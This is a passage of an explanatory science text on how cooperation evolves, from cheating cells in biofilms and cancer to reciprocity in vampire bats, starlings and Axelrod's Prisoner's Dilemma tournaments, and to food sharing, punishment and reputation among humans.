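Another line of experiments began with groups that depend on cooperation. Steenackers, Parijs and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations*, describe how *Pseudomonas fluorescens* evolves in an unshaken tube. Oxygen soon runs out except at the surface. Mutants appear that make a glue and form a floating mat there, close to the air. Then cheats evolve that live in the mat but make no glue. They divide faster than the glue-makers, and eventually the mat weakens and sinks.

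Katrin Hammerschmidt, Paul Rainey and colleagues (2014) asked whether such cheats could serve as a mat's seeds. Unlike glue-makers, cheats can swim freely. Under one regime, a mat could reproduce only by producing cheats. The researchers moved these cheats to a new tube, where some of their descendants had to mutate back into glue-makers and build another mat. Under the other regime, the researchers removed the cheats and started each new mat from glue-makers. In both regimes, mats that failed to reproduce died out and others replaced them.

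When mats reproduced through cheats, they became better at producing new mats, while their cells became worse at multiplying. The fitness of the group had begun to separate from the fitness of its cells, as in an animal whose skin cells divide slowly for the good of the whole. This separation did not appear under the regime that removed cheats. One of the lineages that reproduced through cheats also evolved a genetic switch between the two cell types. In a longer, similar experiment, Michael Barnett and colleagues (2025) saw one lineage evolve a stretch of DNA that mutated up to 10,000 times faster than before, which let it switch quickly between them.

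Cheats can therefore become a primitive germ line, the cells that a body sets aside for reproduction. But the researchers moved the seeds and decided when a mat had failed. In nature, something like scattered reeds in a pond would have to keep the mats apart and let new ones replace those that sank.

### Dividing the work

*Anabaena*, the cyanobacterium whose chains contain about one nitrogen-supplying cell in ten, shows why cells can benefit from specialising. The enzyme that turns nitrogen gas into a usable form stops working in oxygen, and photosynthesis gives off oxygen. Some single-celled cyanobacteria avoid this conflict by photosynthesising during the day and fixing nitrogen at night, while *Anabaena* does the two jobs in different cells. When nitrogen runs short, some cells grow thick walls, shut down the part of photosynthesis that makes oxygen, and begin to fix nitrogen. Their neighbours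 supply them with sugar and receive nitrogen compounds in return.

A cell that specialises in this way never divides again. As it develops, it releases a signal that stops nearby cells from doing the same, which spaces the specialists along the chain. Suppose it gives up one unit of reproduction to supply nine neighbours. Because they are its clones, selection favours the sacrifice if each gains more than one ninth of a unit. If they were unrelated, selection would not favour it however much they gained.

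This is altruism, and it produced something that single cells lack. Rocks about 2.1 billion years old contain what may be resting cells of the same group of cyanobacteria, though such simple shapes are hard to identify. If the identification is right, some cells had probably given up reproduction for their neighbours by then, and the fossils are much better evidence of early cooperation than the layers of a stromatolite.

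Nowak's claim fits this case better than it fit yeast. Cells can gather, stay attached and share currents without evolving to help one another, but it is hard to see how a sterile cell type could evolve unless it helped its relatives.

### Major evolutionary transitions

Biologists call the origin of bodies a **major evolutionary transition**. In the account that John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gave in 1995, units that could once reproduce independently can afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. The merger that produced complex cells and the evolution of insect colonies with sterile workers are other examples. By this standard most of the groups described so far have gone only part of the way:

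| Group | How it forms | Specialised cells | Can its cells reproduce alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stentor* colony | Unrelated cells gather | None | Yes |
| *Myxococcus* fruiting body | Mostly kin gather | Spores, outer rods, cells that die | Yes, while there is food |
| Snowflake yeast | Cells stay attached after dividing | None clearly established | Yes, though a new cluster results |
| *Anabaena* chain | Cells stay attached after dividing | Nitrogen-fixing cells | Yes, except the specialists |
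| Animal | One fertilised egg divides | Many types | No, apart from the germ line |

A group of cells that has only partly become a body can still evolve back toward single-celled life. Muñoz-Dorado and colleagues recount that *Myxococcus* began to lose the ability to build fruiting bodies after scientists kept it for 1,000 generations in shaken liquid, where social behaviour brought no advantage. Repairing a single gene makes early snowflake yeast live as separate cells again. An animal's liver cell cannot return to living alone, because it depends on other organs for food, oxygen and protection.

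### Cancer as renewed cheating

Founding a body from one cell removes inherited differences between its cells, but new mutations appear every time they divide. A mutant that divides when it should not will leave more descendants within the body than its neighbours do. Maley and colleagues describe cancer as this kind of cheating. In 2015 some of them had listed five forms of cooperation that every complex body needs, and in 2025 they added a sixth, staying close together:

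| What cells in a body do | How cancer cells cheat |
|---|---|
| Divide only when the body needs it | Keep dividing |
| Die when damaged or no longer needed | Survive |
| Share out food and oxygen | Take more than their share |
| Do specialised work | Lose or change their specialised form |
| Maintain the material and fluids around them | Stop contributing, or damage them |
| Stay in their own tissue | Invade other tissues and spread |

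All six have forerunners in single-celled life. For instance, microbes stop dividing when food runs out, and biofilms have channels that carry nutrients. Bodies evolved ways to control these abilities for the benefit of the group. Maley and colleagues found cancer, or something like it, in every complex many-celled lineage they examined, as we would expect if all these lineages depend on the same kinds of restraint. The fifth row of the table is less certain, because Maley and colleagues predict that cells gain by neglecting their surroundings, but such neglect is not yet an established mark of cancer.

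A cell in a body can't leave a cheat the way a *Stentor* can leave a poor partner, so the body has to deal with the cheat where it is. Damaged cells often destroy themselves, and immune cells kill many of those that don't. Maley and colleagues think that such defences evolved at least partly to deal with cheats.

Cheating can also harm the cheating cell, because the body's controls on its cells evolved from abilities that single cells needed to survive. A normal cell protects itself by not dividing when food is short, but many cancer cells keep dividing. Some researchers therefore combine fasting with chemotherapy drugs that attack dividing cells. Normal cells stop dividing and are partly protected, while the cancer cells remain exposed.

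Cancer cells sometimes cooperate too. Clusters of cells that break away from a tumour are associated with a greater ability to spread than single cells, and different clones in a tumour may divide the work. A drug that broke up the clusters might weaken the tumour, but Maley and colleagues warn that it could also scatter cancer cells around the body.

Almost all cancers die with the body they grow in, because the next body starts from an egg and a sperm. One rare exception is a tumour of dogs that passes between animals during mating. Its cells have outlived the dog in which they arose by thousands of years.

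## How does reciprocity work between unrelated animals?

Some unrelated animals feed and groom one another for years, even though they lack the shared genes that make the cells of a body cooperate. Trivers (1971) argued in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* that selection can favour such help if the recipient later returns it.

Trivers imagined a drowning man who has a one-in-two chance of dying if nobody jumps in. A rescuer runs a one-in-twenty risk of drowning along with him. If the two men never meet again, the rescuer gains nothing from taking the risk. But if each gets into trouble once and the other rescues him, each has replaced a one-in-two chance of dying with two risks of one in twenty, or about one in ten.

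Reciprocity works only if the recipient gains more from the help than the giver loses by providing it. The two must also meet often enough for the recipient to return the favour, which is more likely in animals that live long and stay in the same group. And they must recognise each other and remember who helped, or a defector could keep taking help from animals it had failed to repay. However, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Biological Altruism* points out, an animal that meets only one or a few partners in its life may not need to tell them apart.

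Trivers thought that several human emotions evolved to regulate reciprocal exchanges. Gratitude, for instance, encourages people to repay help, and moral anger leads them to punish cheaters.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked people to send him computer programs that would play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, the two programs each got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing. Every program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that chose its moves at random.

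Tit-for-tat, the copying strategy submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest of the 14 entries in the first tournament, and it won. Axelrod published the results and invited people to try again. The second tournament had 63 programs, and Axelrod no longer told entrants how long the games would be, because a program can safely defect if its designer knows which round is the last. Tit-for-tat won again, although according to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of such models, many of the new programs would have done much better than it in the first tournament.

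Tit-for-tat won without ever outscoring the program it was playing. It defected only after its partner had, so the best it could do was tie. But it earned 3 points a round with every partner that would cooperate, while more aggressive programs spent much of their time in mutual defection, earning 1 point a round. One of these, Tester, defected at the start to see whether its partner would retaliate. It could exploit programs that didn't, but it finished 46th.

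Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to five properties. It is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it goes back to cooperating as soon as its partner does, it doesn't try to do better than its partner, and it is easy to understand.

A single tournament is weak evidence for a general rule, because many of the programs made random choices. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving programs to run on modern computers and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the time. A program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in the original tournament, won 31% of the time. It plays much like tit-for-tat, but it can escape cycles of retaliation, and every 25 rounds it checks whether its partner seems to be moving at random or mostly defecting.

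The other entrants also helped tit-for-tat. Because they knew it had won the first tournament, many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it, and three quarters of all moves were cooperative. When Knight and colleagues ran a tournament of 272 programs, including many that computers had trained to play well, Borufsen's program came 16th, the best of the original entries. The top programs cooperated with each other and exploited weaker ones.

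### One mistake

Axelrod's programs always made the move their strategies called for, but animals and people sometimes make mistakes. In the table below, two players cooperate until A defects by mistake in round 2. The payoffs are from the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1.

| Round | Tit-for-tat: A, B | Payoffs | Win-stay, lose-shift: A, B | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate, cooperate | 2, 2 | Cooperate, cooperate | 2, 2 |
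| 2 | **Defect**, cooperate | 3, −1 | **Defect**, cooperate | 3, −1 |
| 3 | Cooperate, defect | −1, 3 | Defect, defect | 0, 0 |
| 4 | Defect, cooperate | 3, −1 | Cooperate, cooperate | 2, 2 |
| 5 | Cooperate, defect | −1, 3 | Cooperate, cooperate | 2, 2 |

Both players follow tit-for-tat, so in round 3 B copies A's mistaken defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They swap moves in round 4 and keep taking turns to defect, so each averages 1 per round instead of 2. Only another mistake can end this pattern. It restores cooperation if the player who was about to defect cooperates instead, but if the player who was about to cooperate defects, both will keep defecting. Over a very long game with occasional mistakes, two tit-for-tat players cooperate only half the time, however rare the mistakes are.

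When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves at random, tit-for-tat lost its lead and finished behind Borufsen's program, which came tenth. They add that this test is a little unfair, because many entrants would have written more forgiving programs if they had known that moves would be reversed.

**Generous tit-for-tat** always cooperates after its partner has cooperated, and sometimes does so after a defection. Let g be the chance that it forgives. If g is too high, its partner can profit from defecting. A single defection saves the partner c, but lowers its chance of getting b in the next round from 1 to g. Defecting therefore doesn't pay in a long game if

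b(1 − g) > c, or g < 1 − c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, a player can forgive up to two thirds of defections. If each further round has only a 0.9 chance of being played, the limit falls to 0.63. Near the two-thirds limit, B ignores A's mistake two times out of three. If B retaliates, A is just as likely to let it go, so a mistake leads to an average of only 0.5 retaliations.

**Win-stay, lose-shift** repeats its last move if that move earned one of the two higher payoffs, and otherwise switches. In the table, A earns 3 from its mistake and defects again, while B earns −1 and switches to defection. Both then earn 0, so both switch back to cooperation. Two such players recover after two bad rounds without random forgiveness. The strategy also exploits anyone who always cooperates, because a player who defects by mistake and earns 3 keeps defecting.

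Win-stay, lose-shift does badly against a player that always defects. It cooperates in every other round, because it switches both after being exploited and after mutual defection. The defector averages b/2, or 1.5 here, while two players who cooperate with each other earn 2 each. If b were less than twice c, the defector would earn more than the cooperating players.

### Guessing what a partner values

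Each of these strategies reacts to moves, whatever the reason for them. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built a player that tries to work out what its partner values. They call it the Bayesian Reciprocator. It chooses the action with the highest value of

own payoff + (belief × partner's payoff),

where "belief" is the probability it gives to its partner being another Bayesian Reciprocator. In the donation game, helping is worth −c + belief × b, so the player helps when its belief is greater than c/b. This has the form of Hamilton's rule, with a belief in place of relatedness.

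The belief starts at one half, and the other half is divided among the other types of player. After each move, the player uses Bayes' rule to compare how likely each type was to make that move. Suppose Bob is deciding about Alice, the other possible types are selfish and altruistic, and one move in ten is a mistake. With b = 3 and c = 1, Bob's beliefs would change as follows:

| What Bob sees | Alice is a Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruistic |
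|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Alice refuses help without provocation | 17% | 75% | 8% |
| Alice refuses help after Bob has refused her | 64% | 32% | 4% |

After the unprovoked refusal, Bob's belief that Alice is a Reciprocator is below one third, so he stops helping. He keeps helping after the provoked refusal, because he knows that a fellow Reciprocator would have refused him too. Two tit-for-tat players can't make this distinction, so one mistake keeps them retaliating. Bob also becomes more forgiving as he gets to know Alice. If he were 95% sure that she was a Reciprocator, an unprovoked refusal would lower his belief only to 79%.

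Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues first tested the Reciprocator against selfish and altruistic players in games where one player could give up some of its own payoff to help one or more others. The amount given up, the benefit and the number of options varied from game to game. Players with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied in the next generation. Selfish players won if pairs met only once or twice, but the Reciprocator became the most common type when they met three or more times. With nine meetings, it outcompeted selfish players as long as fewer than about 30% of moves were mistakes.

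In another version, nobody met twice, but players could watch each other's games. Reciprocators did well here too, if enough games were public. They could tolerate many mistaken moves but only a few mistaken observations. When 7.5% of observations were wrong, selfish players took over, because players formed different opinions of one another while believing they had all seen the same thing.

The Reciprocator then played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay/lose-shift and other fixed strategies. Cooperation among the fixed strategies broke down when more than 10% of moves were mistakes. The Reciprocator still did best when 20% to 30% were mistakes.

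These simulations favour the Reciprocator in some ways. It starts out knowing which types of player exist, which no animal does, and it faces no penalty for its elaborate reasoning. Still, the results show that understanding why a partner refused can be very valuable when mistakes are common. Animals may manage with something much simpler, such as learning to avoid individuals they associate with bad experiences.

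### Vampire bats

Common vampire bats live on blood and can starve after a few nights without food. A bat that has fed sometimes regurgitates blood for a hungry roost-mate. The species fits Trivers's conditions well. Females live in stable groups of about 8 to 12 adults, they can live up to 16 years, and *Social Grooming in Bats* reports evidence that they recognise individuals. A meal is also worth more to a starving bat than to one that has just fed.

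Wilkinson (1984), in *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat*, found that food sharing among wild bats depended equally on how closely related two bats were and on how much opportunity they had to return the favour. Other biologists offered explanations that did not need reciprocity. Bats might mistake unrelated bats for relatives, help everyone in a group whose members were related on average, or give in when hungry bats pestered them.

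To test these explanations, Carter and Wilkinson (2013), in *Food sharing in vampire bats*, kept related and unrelated bats together so that all were equally familiar. Over two years they withheld food from 20 bats, one at a time, and recorded which bats fed them. The amount of food a bat had received from another was a better predictor of how much it gave that bat than relatedness was. Of the pairs that shared food, 64% were unrelated, close to the 67% expected if bats ignored kinship. Donors also started the sharing more often than recipients did, which is hard to explain as a response to pestering.

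Two bats may feed each other because they favour the same corner of the cage, for example, rather than because either is responding to what the other gave. Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020), in *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*, therefore watched relationships form from the beginning. They caught 27 adult females at two distant sites in Panama and put strangers together, first in pairs or groups of four, and later in one large group that included young bats born in captivity. Over 15 months they ran 638 trials in which a bat went without food and the others could feed it.

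Bats that were strangers usually groomed each other before they shared food. About half of all possible new pairs began grooming, but only 11% began sharing food. When bat A groomed bat B more and more often, B was more likely to feed A later, and A's grooming stopped increasing after B fed A. Thirteen pairs of former strangers fed each other, compared with about five expected by chance. Kinship made no detectable difference.

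Carter and colleagues think that bats "raise the stakes" by testing a new partner with grooming before they risk giving it blood. A bat loses far less by grooming an unhelpful stranger than by feeding it. Proximity alone can't easily explain the link between grooming and feeding, because the link was even stronger when strangers shared a small cage and were all about equally close to one another. Bats were also quicker to feed strangers when they had no familiar partners. The first donation between strangers came after an average of 18 days in the small groups and 232 days in the large one.

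Nobody has yet shown that a vampire bat gives less to a partner that stops giving. Researchers could test this by preventing one bat in a pair from returning food and measuring whether the other then gives less. Carter and Wilkinson (2015), in *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats*, came close to this test when they removed a hungry bat's usual donors or kept them hungry too. The hungry bats received less food, but those that had fed more non-relatives in earlier years had more donors left and received more than the others. Feeding unrelated bats can therefore serve as insurance, even for a bat that has relatives nearby.

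### Superb starlings

Some animals return favours so slowly that a short study would miss the exchange. Superb starlings live in groups of 7 to 60 birds in the Kenyan savannah. Helpers, many of them unrelated to either parent, feed a breeding pair's chicks and guard the nest. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* (Earl, Carter and colleagues, 2025) draws on 20 years of observations, covering 40 breeding seasons, 410 nests and 563 helpers.

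Helpers favoured relatives, and an increase in relatedness from 0 to 0.19 was associated with 76% more help. But they still helped at an unrelated bird's nest about 39% of the time when they could have helped at a relative's nest that same day. They also preferred certain unrelated breeders over others, so they were not just supporting the group.

These birds can return help because they often switch between breeding and helping. A bird that feeds its neighbour's chicks this year may have chicks of its own next year, while the neighbour is free to help. Earl and colleagues saw such an exchange in 142 of the 528 pairs where they could have observed one. Birds returned help after an average of 272 days. Birds in these pairs helped each other at 2.7 times the rate of other pairs, even after the researchers took kinship into account.

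Immigrants accounted for most of this. Females that stayed in their birth group never bred there, so other birds could not return their help at the nest. They still helped and favoured relatives, as kin selection predicts, though over half of their help went to unrelated birds. Members of the same group evidently help for different reasons.

The researchers would have detected the preference for relatives with only three seasons of data, but they needed at least 27 to detect reciprocity, because most pairs of helper and breeder were seen together on only one day. This may be part of why earlier studies of birds found so little reciprocity.

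### What the sceptics say

A review quoted in *Game theory in biology* concluded that firm evidence of reciprocity in animal societies is rare, and that mutual benefit, coercion and **pseudo-reciprocity** matter more. In pseudo-reciprocity, an animal helps another because the helper benefits as a by-product of the other's survival or success. For example, a starling that keeps its neighbour's chicks alive ends up in a larger group, where it is more likely to survive even if the neighbour does nothing in return.

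Birds that mob predators show how hard it can be to choose between the explanations. In field experiments, pied flycatchers helped neighbours drive off an owl, but mostly refused if those neighbours had failed to help them an hour earlier. This looks like tit-for-tat, but *Game theory in biology* points out that parents with a nest nearby often start the mobbing, and that those who join later take less risk and benefit from driving the predator away. Many joiners belong to other species, and remembering which of them had helped before would be surprisingly demanding.

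The newer studies are good evidence that kinship alone doesn't explain the helping. Bats from distant sites fed each other, and starlings returned help whether or not they were related. The bat experiments also make harassment an unlikely explanation for most food sharing. The evidence on by-product benefits is less conclusive. The starling study counted a pair as reciprocating if each had helped the other at any time, so it can't show that the first bird's help caused the second's. Earl and colleagues acknowledge that pseudo-reciprocity is hard to rule out, and say that identifying the cause would take experiments.

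One such experiment studied dwarf mongooses, which make a distinctive call when on guard. Researchers played recordings of particular animals' calls, so that those animals seemed to have stood guard more than they had. Later that day, their group-mates groomed them more. The recordings changed only what the others heard, so neither kinship nor a real improvement in safety can explain the extra grooming.

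Reciprocity and the other explanations can also both be true. One animal has to help first, and tit-for-tat players do badly when they are rare. Earl and colleagues argue that one-way help must therefore have evolved earlier, through kin selection or by-product benefits, and that reciprocity was added later. If so, finding that a species favours relatives is not evidence against reciprocity. They also blame tit-for-tat for much of the confusion, because it led biologists to look for strict retaliation between two animals that could not leave each other.

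### Choosing partners

Some animals can also respond to poor treatment by leaving. **Partner choice** means picking good partners and leaving bad ones, and it can support cooperation even when neither partner could repay the other in kind.

The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger "client" fish. It prefers to eat the clients' protective mucus, which harms them. A client can't return the favor by removing the cleaner's parasites, and if it bit back, it would lose a cleaner. Redouan Bshary and colleagues found that clients that swim over large areas and can reach several cleaners tend to go elsewhere after poor service. Cleaners serve these visitors before local fish that have nowhere else to go. Local clients chase a cleaner that has bitten them, and it then treats them better.

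A client benefits from leaving a bad cleaner only if the alternatives are good enough. Suppose a visit to a good cleaner is worth 3 to the client, a visit to a bad one is worth 1, and the client loses 0.5 by searching for a new one. If half of all cleaners are good, switching is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 on average, so the client should leave a bad cleaner. If only one in ten is good, switching is worth 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, so the client should stay. Partner choice is therefore weakest where most partners are bad.

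Even organisms without brains can favour the better of several partners. Most land plants give sugar to fungi that live in and around their roots, and get phosphorus and other soil nutrients in return. Toby Kiers and colleagues (2011) grew plants with several species of fungus at once and traced where the sugar went. More of it went to the fungi that supplied more phosphorus. When they gave a fungus access to several roots, it sent more phosphorus to the roots that supplied more sugar.

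This trade between plants and fungi resembles reciprocity in that each partner gets more if it gives more. But a tit-for-tat player withholds help from a partner it will meet again, and both lose while the retaliation lasts. A plant that sends its sugar to a better fungus loses little or nothing, and may never trade with the worse one again. It also needs no record of past exchanges if each root responds to the phosphorus arriving there.

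But plants and fungi don't always trade on equal terms. Florian Walder and colleagues (2012) grew flax and sorghum together, connected by the same fungus. The sorghum supplied most of the sugar, but the flax got most of the phosphorus and nitrogen. The sorghum grew about as well as it did beside another sorghum plant, so giving up the sugar may have done it little harm. When a plant has sugar to spare, there is little selection for being choosy about partners.

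## What keeps people cooperating?

People share food with unrelated neighbours, as vampire bats do, but they also help strangers they will never meet again, and some pay to punish those who don't help. Most experiments on this behaviour use students and small sums of money. But hunter-gatherers share the food they depend on, and anthropologists can weigh what passes between families.

### Sharing food

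*Risk and the evolution of human exchange* (Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues, 2012) discusses the hypothesis that humans came to exchange so much with non-relatives because they depended on large animals, which even good hunters often fail to catch. Hunters who make a kill share it with those who didn't and expect the same in return. Suppose each hunter makes a kill on one day in four. A hunter who eats alone has no fresh meat on 75% of days. If six hunters share every kill, they all go without on only 18% of days.

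A hunter would do better still if he ate from the others' kills and kept his own, so the hypothesis needs some reason for him to share. Gurven (2004), in *To give and to give not*, looked for one in descriptions of 45 foraging and small-scale farming groups. In every group where the two had been compared, people shared large game more widely than small game. Hunters usually kept more than an equal portion. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, a hunter's share of a large animal was almost twice what others received. Among the Hiwi of Venezuela, a family made up about 3% of its village but kept at least 20% of the food it produced. It gave the rest to fewer than six of the 23 other families.

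Kinship partly explains how people share food. In many groups close relatives received more, and among the Hiwi and the Ache of Paraguay this held even after researchers accounted for how near the families lived. Need matters too, since both peoples gave larger shares to families with more people to feed. But the Batak of the Philippines shared with fewer households in the lean season before harvest, when more people were hungry.

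To see whether people give to those who have given to them, researchers measure how closely the food that family A gives B matches what B gives A. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 no connection. Gurven collected these figures, among others:

| Group | All food | Meat |
|---|---|---|
| Dolgan and Nganasan (Siberia) | 0.65 | not measured |
| Aka (central Africa) | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Hadza | not measured | 0.46 |
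| Ache at a settlement | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Ache on forest trips | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Hiwi | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Meriam (Torres Strait) | 0.14 | 0.01 (turtle) |

Most of the correlations are real but modest. Gurven points out that an unequal exchange can still be reciprocity, because a hungry family gains more from a meal than a well-fed one loses by giving it up. He also suggests why the Ache seemed to keep track of roots and fruit better than meat. The amount of fruit someone brings home depends mostly on time spent gathering, while success in hunting depends heavily on luck, so people may judge a hunter by his effort instead of his catch.

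Where past giving doesn't predict sharing, the owner of the food may have little say in who gets it. In **demand sharing**, people ask for or take food from whoever has plenty, and the owner gives in because refusing would be worse than losing the food. Smith, Dyble and colleagues (2016), in *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*, compared demand sharing with reciprocity in six camps of Agta foragers in the Philippines. Households clearly returned one another's gifts in three camps, but not in the other three. On a stability scale from 0 (everyone had been replaced between visits) to 1 (nobody had), the reciprocal camps averaged 0.57 and the others 0.28.

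That is what the repeated donation game predicts, because a favour is worth more if the recipient will still be there to return it. But one of the reciprocal camps was less stable than one of the others, and the reciprocal camps were also about twice as large. Smith and colleagues therefore added two games with 290 people in 18 camps. In the first, players divided tokens, each worth a small cup of rice, between themselves and their camp-mates. In the second, they could take tokens from camp-mates. Players in the first game kept 63% on average, but camp averages ranged from 27% to 100%. Among the 11 camps with a stability score, people gave more where membership changed less. Players favoured relatives and people who gave to them, but in the second game they took from close neighbours and from those who had the most.

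Sharing on demand can still be reciprocal. *Reciprocity on Demand* (Schnegg, 2015) describes communities in northwestern Namibia where anyone may demand food from anyone and usually gets it. In practice, people mostly ask their neighbours, and many pairs of neighbours end up giving to each other about equally often.

Recent work on the Hadza suggests that people can share equally without strongly wanting equality. In 2019 researchers gave 117 adults in 11 camps tokens representing food, sometimes more and sometimes fewer than another community member had. Each adult could then anonymously give tokens away or take more, according to WSU's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers* (2026). *The 'I' in Egalitarianism* (Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the players objected to inequality mainly when they had less. According to Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer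 ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought*, social pressure and demand sharing also help keep Hadza shares fairly equal. If so, an observer who sees equal shares could easily overestimate how much people want to give.

Foragers vary in how they treat people who contribute little. Gurven tells of two Gunwinggu family groups in Australia that agreed to share less with a third because it was producing too little. The third group then worked and shared more, and the other two resumed their usual sharing. But some Batek of Malaysia went on feeding an able-bodied man who did little work, and when an anthropologist asked why they didn't expel him, they answered "because he is a Batek".

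### Public goods in the laboratory

Experiments can show what people do when nobody can demand a share or recognise them later. In the usual version of the public goods game, four strangers each receive 20 tokens and choose how many to contribute to a shared pool. Each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to every player. Experimenters call a player who keeps everything a free rider. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens, but contributions fall over successive rounds, often to very little by the tenth.

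Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr (2001) looked for the cause of this decline by asking 44 students how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three members of their group. To give the students a reason to answer seriously, the experimenters used the answers of one randomly chosen member of each group to set that member's payment. Half were **conditional cooperators**, who gave more if others gave more. About 30% gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 14% matched low contributions but cut their own once the others gave more than about half. Most conditional cooperators gave slightly less than the others' average.

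A mixture like this can make cooperation collapse even if nobody changes strategy. Suppose a group has one free rider and three players who each contribute 12 tokens in the first round, then match the average that the other three members contributed in the previous round. Because the free rider gives 0, that average is 8 for each of the three players after the first round. They therefore contribute 8 in the second round, 5.3 in the third, 3.6 in the fourth and 2.4 in the fifth. They can't withhold from the free rider without also withholding from one another.

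### Punishment

Fehr and Gächter (2002) let players single out free riders. After seeing what the others had contributed, a player could pay 1 token to take 3 from anyone in the group. The 240 students played six rounds with this option and six without it, and never met the same person twice.

If three players each contribute 20 tokens and the fourth contributes none, the free rider ends the round with 44 tokens and the others with 24 each. If the free rider had contributed 20 too, everyone would have had 32. The three contributors can make free riding unprofitable by spending a total of 5 tokens on punishment, which leaves the free rider with 29. But punishment is itself a public good. A contributor who leaves the punishing to the other two saves tokens, and a punisher who moves on to a new group gains nothing if the free rider then contributes more.

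About 84% of the students still punished someone at least once. In roughly three quarters of cases, the punisher had contributed more than average and the person punished had contributed less. Nearly four fifths of the students contributed at least 15 of their 20 tokens in the last round with punishment, while more than half contributed nothing in the last round without it.

Higher contributions don't necessarily leave people richer, because each token spent on punishment takes three more from the person punished, so the group loses four. Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton (2008) compared games of 10 and 50 rounds in which groups stayed together. Over 10 rounds, punishment cost about as much as, or more than, it brought in. Over 50 rounds, groups that could punish earned more, because the threat was usually enough that they seldom had to punish anyone.

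Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) found that punishment works better in some cities than in others. They ran the game with 1,120 people, mostly students, in 16 cities, keeping each group together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In some cities, many players punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. The researchers called this **antisocial punishment**. It was rare in Boston and Copenhagen and common in Athens, Riyadh and Muscat. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston.

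Some of this was probably revenge, since players who had just lost tokens could guess that a high contributor was to blame. Antisocial punishment was also more common where surveys showed more tolerance of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. A comparison of 16 cities can't separate these influences well, but it does show that an option to punish helps only if most people agree on who deserves it.

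Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru, whose families mostly work on their own, to 58% among the whalers of Lamalera in Indonesia, who need large crews. Offers were higher in societies that traded more in markets and gained more from working with non-relatives. In a second project in 2006, Henrich's team let an onlooker pay to punish an unfair division. Some people in each of the 15 populations did so, but the amount of punishment varied greatly, and populations that punished more also tended to give more.

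People also adjust to the group they are in. *The way hunter-gatherers share food shows how cooperation evolved*, in Science News, describes a game in which Hadza players each received four straws of honey and could put any of them into a camp pool, which researchers tripled and divided equally. The researchers repeated the game four times, and many people changed camps in the meantime. Those who moved gave about as much as their new camp-mates did, whatever they had given before. Camps can therefore differ in generosity even if generous people don't seek one another out, which is another way for cooperators to meet mostly cooperators.

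### Reputation

A good reputation can also reward people for contributing, without anyone having to punish those who don't. Manfred Milinski, Dirk Semmann and Hans-Jürgen Krambeck (2002) had groups of six students alternate between a public goods game and rounds in which each could give money to another player who could not directly return it. Donors could see the recipient's record and gave less to those who had not contributed to the public good. Contributions stayed high while the two games alternated, but fell once the students learned that there would be no more rounds of giving.

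Reputation also encourages cooperation outside the laboratory. In California, Erez Yoeli and colleagues (2013) asked residents to join a scheme that let their electricity company turn down air conditioners at times of peak demand, to prevent blackouts. The sign-up sheets hung in shared areas of the buildings. Three times as many people joined when the sheet asked for a name and flat number as when it asked for an anonymous code.

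For reputation to support cooperation, people need a rule for judging one another. The simplest is **image scoring**, under which helping makes someone good and refusing makes someone bad. It goes wrong when somebody refuses to help a defector. Suppose Dan never helps anyone, Ann refuses to help Dan, and Ben then has to decide whether to help Ann:

| Rule | Ann, after refusing Dan | Ben's decision | Ben afterwards |
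|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Bad | Refuses Ann | Bad |
| Refusing a bad person is justified | Good | Helps Ann | Good |

Under image scoring, Ben also becomes a target, as does anyone who refuses him. Ann could have avoided this by helping Dan. With b = 3 and c = 1, she would give up 1 by helping him, but by refusing she could lose the 3 she would have received from Ben. Image scoring therefore encourages people to help defectors, who then have no reason to change.

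The second rule avoids this problem but requires Ben to know about Dan. If he knows only that Ann refused someone, he will misjudge her. Milinski and colleagues found some sign of this difficulty in 2001, when they planted a player who always refused to give. The other students mostly judged one another by how often they had given and made little allowance for whom they had refused.

A rule for judging people can consider only what someone did, or also the recipient's reputation, or the actor's own reputation as well. Among rules that consider all three, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa found eight that keep cooperation stable when people interact in pairs, now known as the "leading eight". Under all eight, people should help those in good standing, and someone in good standing can refuse to help someone in bad standing without losing their own good standing.

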